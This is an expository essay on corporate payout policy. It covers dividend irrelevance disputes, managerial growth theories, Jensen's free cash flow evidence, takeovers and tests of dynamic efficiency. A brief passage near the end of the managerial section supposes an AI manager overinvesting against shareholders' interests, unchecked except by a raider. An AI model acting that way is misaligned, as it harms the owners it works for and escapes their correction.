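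If one company will pay out in year 30 and another never will, their accounts are identical until the payout. Both show capital growing at 10% a year, and an accountant would say that both were earning their cost of capital. The first company's shareholders are saving, but the second company's shareholders own nothing of value unless they can sell their shares or change its policy.

### Prices that depend on later buyers

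An investor in a company that never pays its shareholders can make money by selling the shares to someone else. If a share costs $100 today and sells for $110 next year, the buyer earns 10%. The next buyer pays $110 and hopes to sell for $121, and so on. When the expectation of later buyers holds the price above the value of anything the company will pay out, the price is a bubble.

The price of any share can be split into two parts:

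**price today = present value of payouts up to year T + present value of the share price in year T**

For a company that never pays, the first part is always zero. If the price starts at $100 and rises by 10% a year, and investors discount at 10%, the second part is $100 however large T is, so the equation holds every year. It would also hold if the price had started at $1 or $1 million, so the company's capital and profits play no part in determining the price.

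To rule out a bubble, economists assume that the present value of the price in year T, which is the price divided by (1 + k)ᵀ, tends to zero as T grows. This is often called a transversality condition. If it holds, a share is worth the present value of its payouts, and a share that will never pay anything is worth nothing.

One reason to expect the condition to hold is that later buyers would run out of money if it didn't. Suppose such a company's shares make up 1% of a country's wealth and rise by 10% a year, while the country's total wealth grows by 5%. After about 99 years, the shares would have to be worth as much as all the country's wealth. Nobody could buy them at that price, so nobody should buy them the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to today.

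The argument fails if total wealth grows at least as fast as the bubble, because each generation can then afford to buy the shares from the one before. It also assumes that investors look a century ahead, which many don't. A bubble can last for years when each investor expects to sell before it bursts.

Even if a bubble lasted forever, people as a group would get no money from the company, because they would only be trading its shares with one another.

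A high share price at a company that pays no dividends is not necessarily a bubble. Some companies have paid nothing for decades while investors reasonably expected payouts later. Investors might also expect another company to buy the business for cash.

### The dispute over the 1961 proof

In the example with $100 of cash and $60 of projects, the company does not put the remaining $40 in the bank in any of the three rows. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, argued that this omission undermines the usual reading of Miller and Modigliani. Miller and Modigliani's assumptions force a company to pay out all its free cash flow. The theorem therefore cannot show that a company that pays out very little is worth as much as one that pays out a lot.

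Suppose the company does bank the $40. If the money earns 10% and the company pays shareholders $44 a year later, they have lost nothing. If the company never pays out the $40 or anything it earns, the shares will be worth $1,060 at the end of the year, with no cash on top, and about $964 today instead of $1,000. The company has made the same investments in its business in both cases. On this view, investment determines how much a company can pay its shareholders, but they receive that value only if the company eventually pays it out.

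DeAngelo and Karpoff argue that shareholders could not solve the problem by selling some shares whenever they wanted cash, because the price a buyer will pay already reflects the missing payouts. The same is true of borrowing against the shares. In *Payout Policy Pedagogy* (2007), DeAngelo and DeAngelo proposed that business schools replace dividend irrelevance in their teaching with the principle of "full payout", under which a company should distribute the full value its investments generate.

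Diamond defended Miller and Modigliani's original theorem in Chicago Booth Review. He argued that putting $40 in the bank is itself an investment decision, and that they had explicitly held investment fixed. He thought they would have agreed that hoarding cash could change a company's value. He also denied that they had overlooked buybacks, since their equations allow the number of new shares to be negative. In his view, the dispute between activists and Apple, Microsoft and Cisco over returning cash was really about whether cash was a wise investment.

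Much of this disagreement is about what "bad investment" means. Diamond can call permanent retention a bad investment because he judges it by the cash that reaches shareholders, who give up $40 and get nothing back. But a company that earns 10% on every dollar it keeps passes the usual test of a good investment, even if it never pays its shareholders anything.

Magni (2007), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, tried to settle the question with algebra. Magni subtracts each year's free cash flow from that year's dividend. The difference is negative when the company retains money and positive when it pays out more than its free cash flow and sells shares to cover the gap. If these differences, discounted at the cost of capital, add up to zero over the company's life, its dividend policy does not affect its value. At a 10% cost of capital, a company meets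 this condition if it keeps $40 this year and pays an extra $44 next year, or if it pays an extra $60 this year and $66 less next year. Magni concluded that retention is harmless as long as the retained money earns the cost of capital.

But his proof assumes that the company closes down and pays out everything at a fixed date. He calls this assumption "by no means restrictive", which is true for a company that will pay eventually. If the company may never pay, though, the proof depends mostly on the closing date, which guarantees that shareholders get the money. Without it, every retained dollar could earn exactly 10% and the shareholders could still receive nothing.

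Magni does agree with DeAngelo and DeAngelo that retention gives managers more control. A company that sells new shares has to find willing buyers, but managers who keep cash can decide how to use it, and may use it for their own ends. Handley's *Dividend policy* (2008) likewise reconciled the two sides through buybacks and the costs of managers who don't act in shareholders' interests.

### Whether a buyer would force the payout

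If a company held $1,745 and its shares were almost worthless because nobody expected a payout, someone could buy the shares cheaply, take control and collect the money. Aivazian and Callen (2023) use this kind of reasoning in *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance* to reject the 2006 criticism. They argue that if bargaining costs nothing, a new owner will take over any company that pays out too little and correct its policy, so a company could not carry out a plan never to pay.

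DeAngelo and Karpoff accept that costless bargaining would have this result. They reply that DeAngelo and DeAngelo were describing the choices open to a company, and had clearly distinguished these from the choices it would make. They add that the pressure on the company comes from the economist Ronald Coase's theory of bargaining and is absent from Miller and Modigliani's proof. In the proof, every policy is equally good, so nobody has a reason to take over the company to change its policy.

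Takeovers are expensive in practice, and a buyer has to get enough votes. At a company such as SpaceX, which has a controlling shareholder, a buyer could acquire everyone else's shares and still have to persuade that shareholder to sell or to agree to the payout.

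## Managers who prefer growth to payouts: theories and tests, 1959–2007

If a company is expensive to take over, its managers can keep some profit that the shareholders would rather receive. From the late 1950s, economists tried to work out how much managers would keep and what they would do with it. Berle and Means had argued that many managers were free to choose, and the new theories gave reasons they would choose growth.

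### Growth and the raider

The economist William Baumol noticed that when he asked managers how business was, they told him about their sales. In *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), he proposed that managers try to sell as much as they can, as long as they earn enough profit to satisfy the shareholders. Suppose a company could earn $100 on sales of $1,000, or cut its prices and earn $80 on sales of $1,200. If $80 is enough for the shareholders, Baumol's managers will cut the prices. The company never earns the other $20, so it can't retain it. The money goes to its customers, as it did to Ford's customers when he cut the price of his car.

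The British economist Robin Marris applied the idea to growth in a 1963 article, *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise*, and a 1964 book, *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism*. In his model, managers want to grow the company as fast as they can without losing their jobs. As Koutsoyiannis (1975) summarizes it, demand for the company's products and its supply of capital must grow together, and managers are limited by their team's skills and their own wish for job security.

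Retaining more profit pays for faster growth. But to sell the extra output, the company has to enter new markets, advertise more and train new managers in a hurry, so beyond some point it earns less on each dollar of assets. Marris measured the effect on shareholders with the valuation ratio, which is the market value of the company divided by the value of its assets. (Economists now usually call a very similar ratio Tobin's Q.) For a company that has no debt and grows only by retaining profit, the constant-growth formula gives

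**valuation ratio = (profit rate − growth rate) / (cost of capital − growth rate)**

where the profit rate is profit divided by assets. With a cost of capital of 10% and some invented profit rates, a company with $100 of assets might face these choices:

| Growth a year | Profit | Retained | Paid out | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12 | $0 | $12 | $120 |
| 3% | $12 | $3 | $9 | $129 |
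| 6% | $10 | $6 | $4 | $100 |
| 7% | $9 | $7 | $2 | $67 |
| 8% | $8 | $8 | $0 | $0 |

The shareholders would choose 3% growth, and managers who cared only about growth would choose 8%. But if the company grows at 7%, a raider can buy all the shares for $67, slow growth to 3% and own a company worth $129. The raider also has to pay lawyers and bankers, and offer shareholders more than the market price. If these costs total $30, a raid is profitable when the company grows at 7% but not when it grows at 6%. The managers can therefore safely choose 6% growth, which costs the shareholders $29.

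If a raid costs $70, the managers can grow the company at 7%. If nobody can take over the company, they can retain all the profits, and the shareholders receive nothing.

There is some evidence that raiders behave this way. Marris (1998), in *The Completed Micro Model*, cites a study that compared American takeover targets with similar companies that were not targets. The valuation ratio was in effect the only clear difference between the two groups. But a company can have a low valuation ratio because its managers are incompetent or its industry is dying, so the study doesn't show that the targets had grown too fast. Managers also have trouble using the ratio as a guide because, as *Marris Model* points out, many things besides growth affect it.

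In *Growth and Valuation in 'Managerial' Theory*, Baker modeled managers who choose a strategy under uncertainty and found no general reason to expect them to see their own preferences as different from those of investors. A manager who sincerely overrates the company's projects will retain too much profit without meaning to deprive investors of it.

### Companies that avoid asking for money

John Kenneth Galbraith thought that retained profit mattered mainly because it kept outsiders from interfering. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that modern products take years of planning by large groups of specialists, whom he called the technostructure, and that bankers and shareholders could only get in their way. A company that borrows has to answer the lender's questions, but it needs nobody's approval to use its own profits. As long as the company earns enough to pay a steady dividend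 and finance itself, the shareholders stay quiet and the technostructure can pursue growth.

Managers of the time had a more flattering explanation. *Valuation and Shareholder Wealth Maximization* (Park, 2022) describes how they saw themselves as trustees balancing the interests of everyone with a stake in the company. Supporters of this view also believed managers could value a business better than the stock market could. If they were right, a company that financed itself might carry out good projects that investors would have turned down.

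Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed the conflict between owners and managers in terms of agency costs, the losses and expenses that arise when one person manages another's money. A founder who owns a whole company and spends $100 of its money on a nicer office bears the full $100. After selling 90% of the shares, the founder bears only $10 and is likely to spend more on such things. But buyers can foresee this and will pay less for the shares, so the founder pays for much of the expected waste at the time of the sale. Founders therefore have a reason to accept audits, outside directors and other limits on themselves.

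Easterbrook (1984), in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, argued against Berle and Means that investors hand over their money willingly, so managers who want it have to offer terms that investors like. He cited a study of 140 companies that moved their legal home to Delaware between 1927 and 1977. Delaware law gave managers unusual freedom, but the companies' shares did about 2.9% better than expected in the eighty days around the move. Many of these companies had already been doing well, so investors may have been responding to other good news.

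The argument works best when a company needs outside money. Once it can fund itself from profits, its managers don't have to offer investors anything to get more capital. Easterbrook himself thought the hardest questions in corporate law concerned changes managers make to the rules after a company has raised its capital.

In another 1984 paper, *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends*, he suggested that dividends help with this problem. As Utopia, You Are Standing in It's *Why do companies pay dividends?* explains, a company that pays dividends uses up its cash and so has to borrow or sell new shares. Each time it does, lenders, investment bankers and new investors look closely at its plans. (The second explanation was that managers, whose careers depend on one company, avoid risks that shareholders would take. Paying out cash and borrowing keeps the company from becoming too safe.)

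If a company earns $100, has $100 of projects, pays a $40 dividend and sells $40 of new shares, its net payout is zero, but outsiders have inspected the projects. Fees and lower share prices cost listed American companies about 6% to 8% of the money they raise by selling shares, according to Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*. On a $40 issue, the inspection would therefore cost about $3. A company with good projects and honest managers would do better to skip both the dividend and the share issue.

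Dividends bring in inspectors, but in the largest companies they also prevent a huge buildup of cash. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* calculates what would have happened if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid any. They would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of their assets, instead of $160 billion, and they had no better projects to spend it on.

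### Jensen and the oil companies

Jensen worried most about companies that earn far more than they can invest well. He gave several reasons why their managers would rather spend the money than pay it out. A larger company gives its managers more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Many companies also reward middle managers with promotions instead of bonuses, and such a company has to keep growing to create enough senior posts.

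His main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and the industry made enormous profits. But people then used less oil, exploration became more expensive and interest rates rose, so the industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve. It needed to shrink just when it had the most money. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey.

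The oil companies kept looking for oil. One estimate for 30 large companies put their pretax return on exploration and development in 1982–1984 below 10%. Other estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment and a manufacturing company.

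The managers may simply have expected oil prices to keep rising, as many people did in the 1970s, but investors had doubts at the time. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that when an oil company announced more spending on exploration between 1975 and 1981, its share price tended to fall, whereas industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. This is some of Jensen's best evidence, because it doesn't rely on hindsight about the oil market.

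Jensen's remedy was debt. Suppose a company has $100 a year of free cash flow and no good use for it. Its managers can announce a higher dividend, but they can cut it later. If the company instead borrows $1,000 at 8% to buy back shares, it owes $80 a year in interest. Its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay, so managers can't cut the interest payments as they could a dividend.

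If the lenders are people, people as a group receive no cash from the first step, because the lenders supply the $1,000 that the shareholders get. But the group gains a legal right to $80 a year that the directors could previously choose not to pay.

Share prices generally moved as Jensen predicted. They rose by an average of 21.9% over two days when companies offered debt in exchange for ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9% when companies did the reverse. The tax deduction for interest could explain part of the gain, but prices also rose when companies offered preferred shares in exchange for ordinary shares, and preferred shares have no such deduction. These price changes may also reflect news about the business, since managers who take on debt are presumably confident that they can repay it.

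Debt suits only some companies. A fast-growing company with excellent projects has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense and already has to ask investors for money. If it also owes large interest payments, it may have to give up good projects or go bankrupt after one bad year.

### What companies did with unexpected money

Companies usually have more cash when their prospects are good, so it is hard to tell whether they invest because of the cash or because of the prospects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that received a lot of money for reasons unrelated to their current business. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits, then dropped cases where the award was small or the verdict might have improved the winner's prospects. This left 11 companies, most of which had sued over discontinued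 products or past events. The median award, after tax and legal fees, was 22% of the company's assets.

These companies had few good ways to invest the money. Their median Tobin's Q was 0.52, which means investors valued them at about half of what their assets had cost. If managers were serving shareholders, they should have paid out most of the award or repaid debt. The table shows what the median company did with each $100.

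| Use of the award | Amount per $100 |
|---|---|
| Buying other businesses over about four years | $101 |
| Increase in yearly spending on plant and equipment | $6 |
| Extra dividends | $0 |
| Extra share buybacks | $15 |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | $16 |
| Increase in long-term debt | $15 |

(Each figure is a separate median, so they don't add up to $100.)

DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. Most of the buybacks were from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Howell, a maker of car parts, bought out members of the founder's family and the company it had sued, while the founder's son, who was chief executive, raised his stake from 30% to 53%.

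The main rival explanation is that these companies had good projects but could not raise the money for them, because investors could not tell good projects from bad. One company, Jamesbury, fits this fairly well. It started building a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award. But the others put little of the money into their existing businesses, and several of them soon sold or closed the new ones they had bought. Three years later, the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had earned 10% on the money it put into research, plant and acquisitions. (On one of the two alternative measures the loss was close to zero.)

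The three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers may have to waste cash to stay independent, because a company that keeps its cash attracts buyers who will waste it instead. This explanation rests on only three companies. The whole sample was also small. Most of the companies in it were in poor shape, and managers of a failing business have especially strong reasons to find another one.

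In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Owen Lamont studied oil companies that suddenly lost cash when the oil price collapsed in 1986. Their divisions unrelated to oil cut investment compared with other companies in the same industries. Most of the cuts came in divisions that the rest of the company had been subsidizing the year before.

Lamont's test shows more clearly than the surtax evidence from the 1930s that cash affects investment, because the price of oil did not change the prospects of the divisions he studied. But it doesn't show whether the lost investment was worthwhile. The oil companies may have been wasting money on these divisions while oil was expensive, or they may have had to abandon good projects when the price fell.

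### Acquisitions and overinvestment

In *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999), Jarrad Harford judged how well managers spend cash by looking at how investors react when they spend it. Companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to try to buy other companies, often in unrelated industries. Investors lowered the value of these bidders by about 7 cents for each excess dollar of cash they held, and the merged businesses later performed worse than expected.

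Investors might mark down a bidder's shares partly because the bid reveals that the firm has run out of good projects of its own, which would be bad news even if the acquisition were sensible. The later fall in performance makes it less likely that this is the only reason.

Scott Richardson tried to measure the waste across the whole market in *Over-investment of Free Cash Flow* (2006). He estimated how much each company should invest, given its growth prospects, age, size, debt and past investment, and counted anything above that as overinvestment. Companies with positive free cash flow overinvested about 20% of it on average, and overinvestment was less common where activist shareholders were present.

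Richardson's measure depends heavily on the estimate of what each company should invest. If managers know of a good project that doesn't show up in the company's accounts or share price, his method counts the spending on it as waste. Companies with the best hidden projects may also have the most cash, because their earlier projects went well. His figure is therefore more useful for comparing groups of companies than for estimating how much money they wasted.

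Even his estimate leaves about 80% of free cash flow for other uses, and much of that stayed in the company as cash and other financial assets. Managers did not spend every spare dollar on expansion, though the managers in Jensen's theory would like to. They might have been holding what economists call precautionary cash, which is money saved to get through bad years or to pay for later projects.

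### Dividends and shareholders' legal rights

If managers prefer to keep cash, dividends should be higher where shareholders have more power to demand them. But where the law protects shareholders poorly, managers might pay generous dividends to earn investors' trust, so that their firms can sell more shares later. Dividends would then be higher where legal protection is weaker.

Rafael La Porta and three co-authors compared these possibilities in *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (2000), using more than 4,000 companies in 33 countries. Companies paid higher dividends where the law gave minority shareholders better protection. In those countries, fast-growing companies paid less than slow-growing ones, which suggests that shareholders will wait for their money if the company has good prospects and they can make it pay later.

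Legal systems differ in many other ways, including how they tax dividends and how often one family controls a company, so the comparison can't show that shareholders' rights alone caused the difference. But it suggests that shareholders often get dividends because they have the power to demand them, and that managers don't reliably choose to pay them where the law protects shareholders poorly.

### The value of a dollar inside a company

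Shareholders who expect managers to waste a company's cash should value each dollar of it at less than a dollar. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2005), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, tested this on 1,958 American companies from 1990 to 2003. They measured each company's governance in several ways, including its number of takeover defenses and the share of its stock held by institutions with stakes above 5%. For each year, they compared a company's share return with that of similar companies and estimated how much of the difference was associated with the change in the company's cash.

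The published version, *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings* (2007), reports that investors valued a dollar of cash in a poorly governed company at $0.42 to $0.88, depending on the measure of governance. Good governance about doubled that value.

Poorly governed companies spent their cash quickly. In the draft, companies with many takeover defenses used up more than half of their excess cash within five years, while those with few defenses kept theirs. In *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings*, Harford, Mansi and Maxwell found that companies with weak shareholder rights and excess cash had lower profits and valuations, and that investors seemed to expect them to overpay for acquisitions. A large cash reserve is therefore an unreliable sign of bad management, since the worst managers may already have spent theirs.

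The estimates of a dollar's value are much less certain than they look. Halford and colleagues repeated the calculation and found a far smaller effect. Using takeover defenses to measure governance, they valued a dollar at $0.88 in poorly governed companies and $1.23 in well-governed ones, compared with $0.42 and $1.62 in the published paper. They could get closer to the published numbers only by not limiting extreme observations, although according to the paper these had been limited.

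Cash can reasonably be worth a little more than its face value. If a company would lose 8% of any money it raised, each dollar it already holds saves it from raising about $1.09. But a value of $1.62 would mean that an ordinary well-governed company lost 38% of the money it raised, which is far too high.

Halford and colleagues also found that the method valued a dollar at $1.07 for companies whose cash was rising and $0.15 for companies whose cash was falling. A dollar should be worth about the same whether a company has just gained it or lost it. The gap most likely arises because changes in cash come with other news about the business, and the method includes the effect of that news in the value of the cash. Investors may still discount cash in badly run companies, but the $0.42 estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

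Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) call the evidence inconclusive on whether a company's own governance affects how much cash it holds, and on whether poor governance combined with large cash holdings lowers the company's value.

### Takeovers, buyouts and activists

In the 1980s, raiders took over or threatened many companies of the kind Jensen described. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, he put the value of American takeovers and similar deals at about $180 billion a year in 1985 and 1986. There were 63 deals worth more than $1 billion in those two years, compared with seven in all the years before 1980. By then, raiders could borrow so much that a company's size no longer protected it.

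The threat of takeover forced the oil companies Phillips and Unocal to restructure, and Arco did so voluntarily. Each spent more than $4 billion buying back between 25% and 53% of its shares, and all three raised dividends and cut exploration. Their shareholders gained a total of $6.6 billion. When another oil company, Diamond Shamrock, cut its dividend and increased exploration, its value fell by 2%.

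In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors buys a company, mostly with borrowed money. Public shareholders typically received more than 50% above the market price, and the company then had to use its cash to pay its lenders. The debt was sometimes ten times the value of the new owners' shares. Top managers often got 15% to 20% of those shares, so they gained when the company stopped spending on poor projects. Jensen noted that very few buyouts had ended in bankruptcy, but that a proper test would require another recession. A recession began in 1990, and many of the buyouts from the late 1980s defaulted.

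*A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) distinguishes takeovers meant to exploit new opportunities from those that force a company to close or shrink a business. Takeovers of the second kind can get money out of a declining industry. But companies with too much cash also make acquisitions, so a takeover can move a company's money from one set of wasteful managers to another, as Blanchard and colleagues feared.

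By the early 1990s hostile takeovers had become much harder. Many companies had adopted poison pills, which make a raid prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount. Many states had passed laws against hostile bids, and the market for the risky bonds used to finance these bids had collapsed. In Marris's model, each of these changes raises the cost of a raid and lets managers retain more of the firm's profits.

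Raiders had never been much of a threat to companies with a large inside owner. Morck's *Management ownership and market valuation* cites a 1979 finding that no company whose insiders owned more than 30% had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover.

Some investors bought smaller stakes and demanded payouts. The investor Kirk Kerkorian pressed Chrysler to distribute part of its nearly $8 billion in cash, and tried to take control of the company in 1995. By the 2000s, hedge funds were running many such campaigns. Alon Brav and co-authors studied campaigns from 2001 to 2006 in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008). They found that share prices rose by about 7% around the announcement, and that the companies later raised their payouts. But hedge funds may pick companies that were about to pay out more anyway.

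American companies did pay out more after takeovers became difficult. Annual payouts rose from 2.7% of assets in 1971–1999 to 4.1% in 2000–2017, according to the Cato Institute's *Corporate Reinvestment*. Raiders can't be the direct cause of most of this rise, since it came after their busiest years. Pay in shares and stock options, which became much more common in the 1990s, gave executives a stronger interest in the share price. Economists' ideas may also have mattered. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with influencing how American companies are run. Some of the rise may have come from companies growing older and running out of good projects. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, companies that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate the stock market by value and earnings.

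### Which parts depend on human motives

The managers in these theories mostly want growth because they want higher pay, more power, promotions and safe jobs. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, add that a chief executive can expand the company in directions that suit his or her own talents, which makes replacing that person more expensive. In Easterbrook's theory, managers avoid risk to protect their careers. An AI system that had no salary or career, and did not care whether it stayed in charge, would have none of these reasons to withhold a payout, though the human executives and directors around it still might.

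Many of the remedies also depend on human motives. The managers in Marris's model stop at 6% growth because they fear losing their jobs, and executives who own shares want the share price to rise. A threat of dismissal or a grant of stock options might have no effect on an AI system.

But a raider who wins enough votes can replace a company's managers, human or AI, and lenders can go to court when the company doesn't pay, even if the managers fear neither. Outsiders also still struggle to judge a company's projects, and a company that finances itself avoids their questions whether its managers are greedy, mistaken or right. Competition might also favor companies that retain more, whatever their managers want.

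An AI system told by its owners to maximize the company's size could overinvest without any human motive. It would have the same goal as Marris's managers, but without their fear of dismissal it might choose 8% growth, and the shareholders would have to find a corporate raider to stop it.

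## Whether companies as a group pay out more than they take in, 1965–2026

One company can keep its profit for decades without leaving people overall short of money, if other companies pay out enough. To see whether companies as a group give their owners money to live on, economists use the national accounts, which record what a country produces and who gets the income from it.

### Wages, profit and what is left to consume

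Imagine a country with no government and no foreign trade. People consume part of what it produces, and companies invest the rest in buildings, machines and inventories:

output = consumption + investment

All of the output is also somebody's income. It goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent:

output = wages + capital income

Putting the two together gives

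**consumption = wages + (capital income − investment)**

The part in brackets is what companies send to households on top of wages. It works like net payout in the owners' cash identity, except that it also includes interest and rent.

If output is $100, capital income is $33 and investment is $25, then wages are $67 and people consume $75. If workers spend all their wages, that leaves $8 for owners to consume. If workers instead save $10 and buy shares with it, they consume $57 and owners can consume $18, but total consumption is still $75.

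If wages fall to zero, all $100 is capital income, and people can consume only what companies don't invest. They could consume $75 if companies still invested $25, but only $1 if companies invested $99.

Companies as a group can't keep goods from people just by leaving money in the bank. If they invest $25 and bank $75, they still have $75 worth of goods to sell. Either somebody buys those goods or companies stop producing them. Banks might lend the companies' deposits to households, who would spend the money and owe it back. They would have enough to eat but would go deeper into debt to the companies every year.

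### How a country can have too much capital

More investment usually means more output later. But in 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that it doesn't always let a country eventually consume more, even when markets are competitive and people plan sensibly.

The reason is that a growing economy has to keep adding capital just to maintain the same amount per worker. The table uses invented figures for a country that grows at 3% a year. Output here is what remains after replacing worn-out machines.

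| Capital | Output | Investment needed to grow at 3% | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | $12 | $88 |
| $500 | $106 | $15 | $91 |
| $600 | $108 | $18 | $90 |
| $700 | $109 | $21 | $88 |

The last $100 of capital adds $1 a year to output but requires another $3 a year of investment. People with $700 of capital could consume $200 of it at once and then consume $91 a year instead of $88. The level of capital that allows the most consumption, here $500, is called the golden rule level. At that level, an extra dollar of capital earns exactly the growth rate.

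A country with more capital than this has overaccumulated and could make some people better off without making anyone worse off. An economy that has not overaccumulated is dynamically efficient.

People in Diamond's model live for two periods. They work when young and save part of their wages by buying capital, which they live on when old, so they need to save even if capital earns very little. If capital earns 1% in the country with $700 of it, its owners earn $7 a year while companies invest $21. The young provide the other $14 out of their wages. Old people can still sell their shares, but companies as a group take in more from households than they pay out every year.

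### The 1989 test

Economists had usually tested for overaccumulation by comparing the return on capital with the growth rate, but they could get opposite answers depending on which return they chose. American companies' accounts suggested that capital earned about 10%, far more than the growth rate. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, earned only 0.3% a year after inflation from 1926 to 1986, far less than the growth rate.

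Abel, Mankiw and colleagues explained in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989) why a low return on Treasury bills is weak evidence that a country has too much capital. An asset may produce income every year and still be risky to own, because its price can fall. If people worry enough about that risk, they will accept a return of zero or less on something safe, even in a country that does not have too much capital.

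They proposed comparing capital income with investment instead:

- If capital income always exceeds investment by at least some fixed percentage of the market value of capital, the economy is dynamically efficient.
- If investment always exceeds capital income by at least some such percentage, the economy has too much capital.
- In any other case, the test is inconclusive.

For example, suppose machines last one year, and a country invests $100 every year and earns $90 from it the next. This year people invest only $90 and consume an extra $10. Next year's output is then $9 lower, so they invest $9 less than usual and consume the usual amount. The year after that they invest $8.10 less, then $7.29 less, and so on. The cuts shrink towards zero, and nobody ever has to consume less than usual to make up for the extra $10.

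If each $100 returned $110 instead, the cuts would grow to $11, then $12.10, and after 25 years they would exceed the $100 available. Somebody would then have to consume less because of the first $10.

Abel and colleagues applied the test to the United States from 1929 to 1985. These are some of their figures, as percentages of gross national product (GNP), a measure of the country's total output:

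| Year | Capital income | Investment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 32.6% | 16.1% | 16.5% |
| 1933 | 24.6% | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| 1950 | 28.4% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| 1973 | 25.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| 1985 | 28.0% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

Capital income exceeded investment by more than 8% of GNP in every year. It also exceeded investment in England, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984. This was true even of Japan, which had seemed the most likely exception because it invested so much. In 1984 Japan invested 28% of GNP, compared with 18% in the United States, but its capital income was also higher, at 38% compared with 28%.

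Some of this capital income never passed through a company, such as the estimated rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes, which nobody receives in cash. When Abel and colleagues looked only at American companies outside finance, they again found that more money went out than came in. But they counted interest and taxes as money going out, so a company could have contributed to that result without paying its shareholders anything.

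They also acknowledged that the test assumes capital income is a return on past investment. Land earns rent although nobody built it, and a monopoly earns more than its factories would in a competitive market. They estimated that land rents were about 5% of American income, too little to change the result. They thought monopoly profits were small because, on average, companies' market value had been no higher than about the cost of replacing their assets.

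### Geerolf's reassessment

Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, repeated the test for 16 countries with newer data and two corrections. First, he counted as wages two-thirds of the income of people who run their own practices, such as doctors and lawyers, because that income is mostly pay for their work and only partly a return on their offices and equipment. Second, he estimated land rents separately for each country. In Japan, where land is scarce, they came to about 17% of output, compared with the 5% that Abel and colleagues had estimated for the United States.

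After these corrections, no country clearly passed the test. Investment exceeded capital income in Japan and South Korea, which Geerolf took as evidence that both had overaccumulated capital. For most of the others, including the United States, the result was inconclusive.

Geerolf put less weight on South Korea, because the test applies to economies that have caught up with richer ones, and South Korea may still have been building up its capital. His result for Japan depends heavily on his estimate of land rents, which assumes that if land makes up 40% of a country's assets, it also earns 40% of the capital income. But Abel and colleagues had noted that Japanese land seemed to earn very little rent for its price. If so, Geerolf subtracted too much land rent from capital income, and Japan might not fail the test.

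The American result also depends on Geerolf's choice to count corporate taxes, about 2.3% of output, as capital income. If workers or customers bear those taxes, through lower wages or higher prices, the United States fails too. In a later, unfinished draft, Geerolf (2019) asserts that an extra dollar of capital earns far less than the growth rate everywhere, but gives little of the argument needed to support this.

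Other economists have questioned the 1989 result without agreeing on an answer. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul, in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, objected that the test assumes a great deal about how the economy will behave in the future. Using a different test, they found that the United States had not overaccumulated capital. Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani, in *Dynamic efficiency in world economy*, applied the 1989 test to a larger dataset and found that major economies became less efficient and then more efficient. They concluded that countries are not necessarily dynamically efficient.

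Even if Geerolf is right about Japan, Japanese companies and land may still have paid their owners something. He subtracted land rents because nobody had to invest to create the land, but landlords could still spend the rents. A test of whether a country invests too much has to leave out land rents and monopoly profits, but a measure of how much its owners can consume has to include them.

### What American companies paid their shareholders

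Much of the public argument about payouts has been over whether companies pay out too much. The economist William Lazonick calculated in 2014 that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had spent 91% of their profits from 2003 to 2012 on buybacks and dividends. He argued that this left them little for investment or higher pay for employees.

Fried and Wang (2018), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, found an even higher figure, 96%, for 2007–2016, but objected that it ignored the money shareholders put back in by buying new shares. Their totals for those ten years were:

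| | S&P 500 companies | All public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | $7.0 trillion | $8.0 trillion |
| New shares issued | $3.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Net payout | $3.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Net payout as a share of profit | 50% | 41% |

Net payout was lower for all public companies than for the S&P 500 because the smaller companies as a group received about $0.4 trillion more from shareholders than they paid out. Investment in research and equipment rose to a record, and companies' cash grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. These figures are strong evidence that payouts were not draining public companies as a group, although some companies may have paid out too much.

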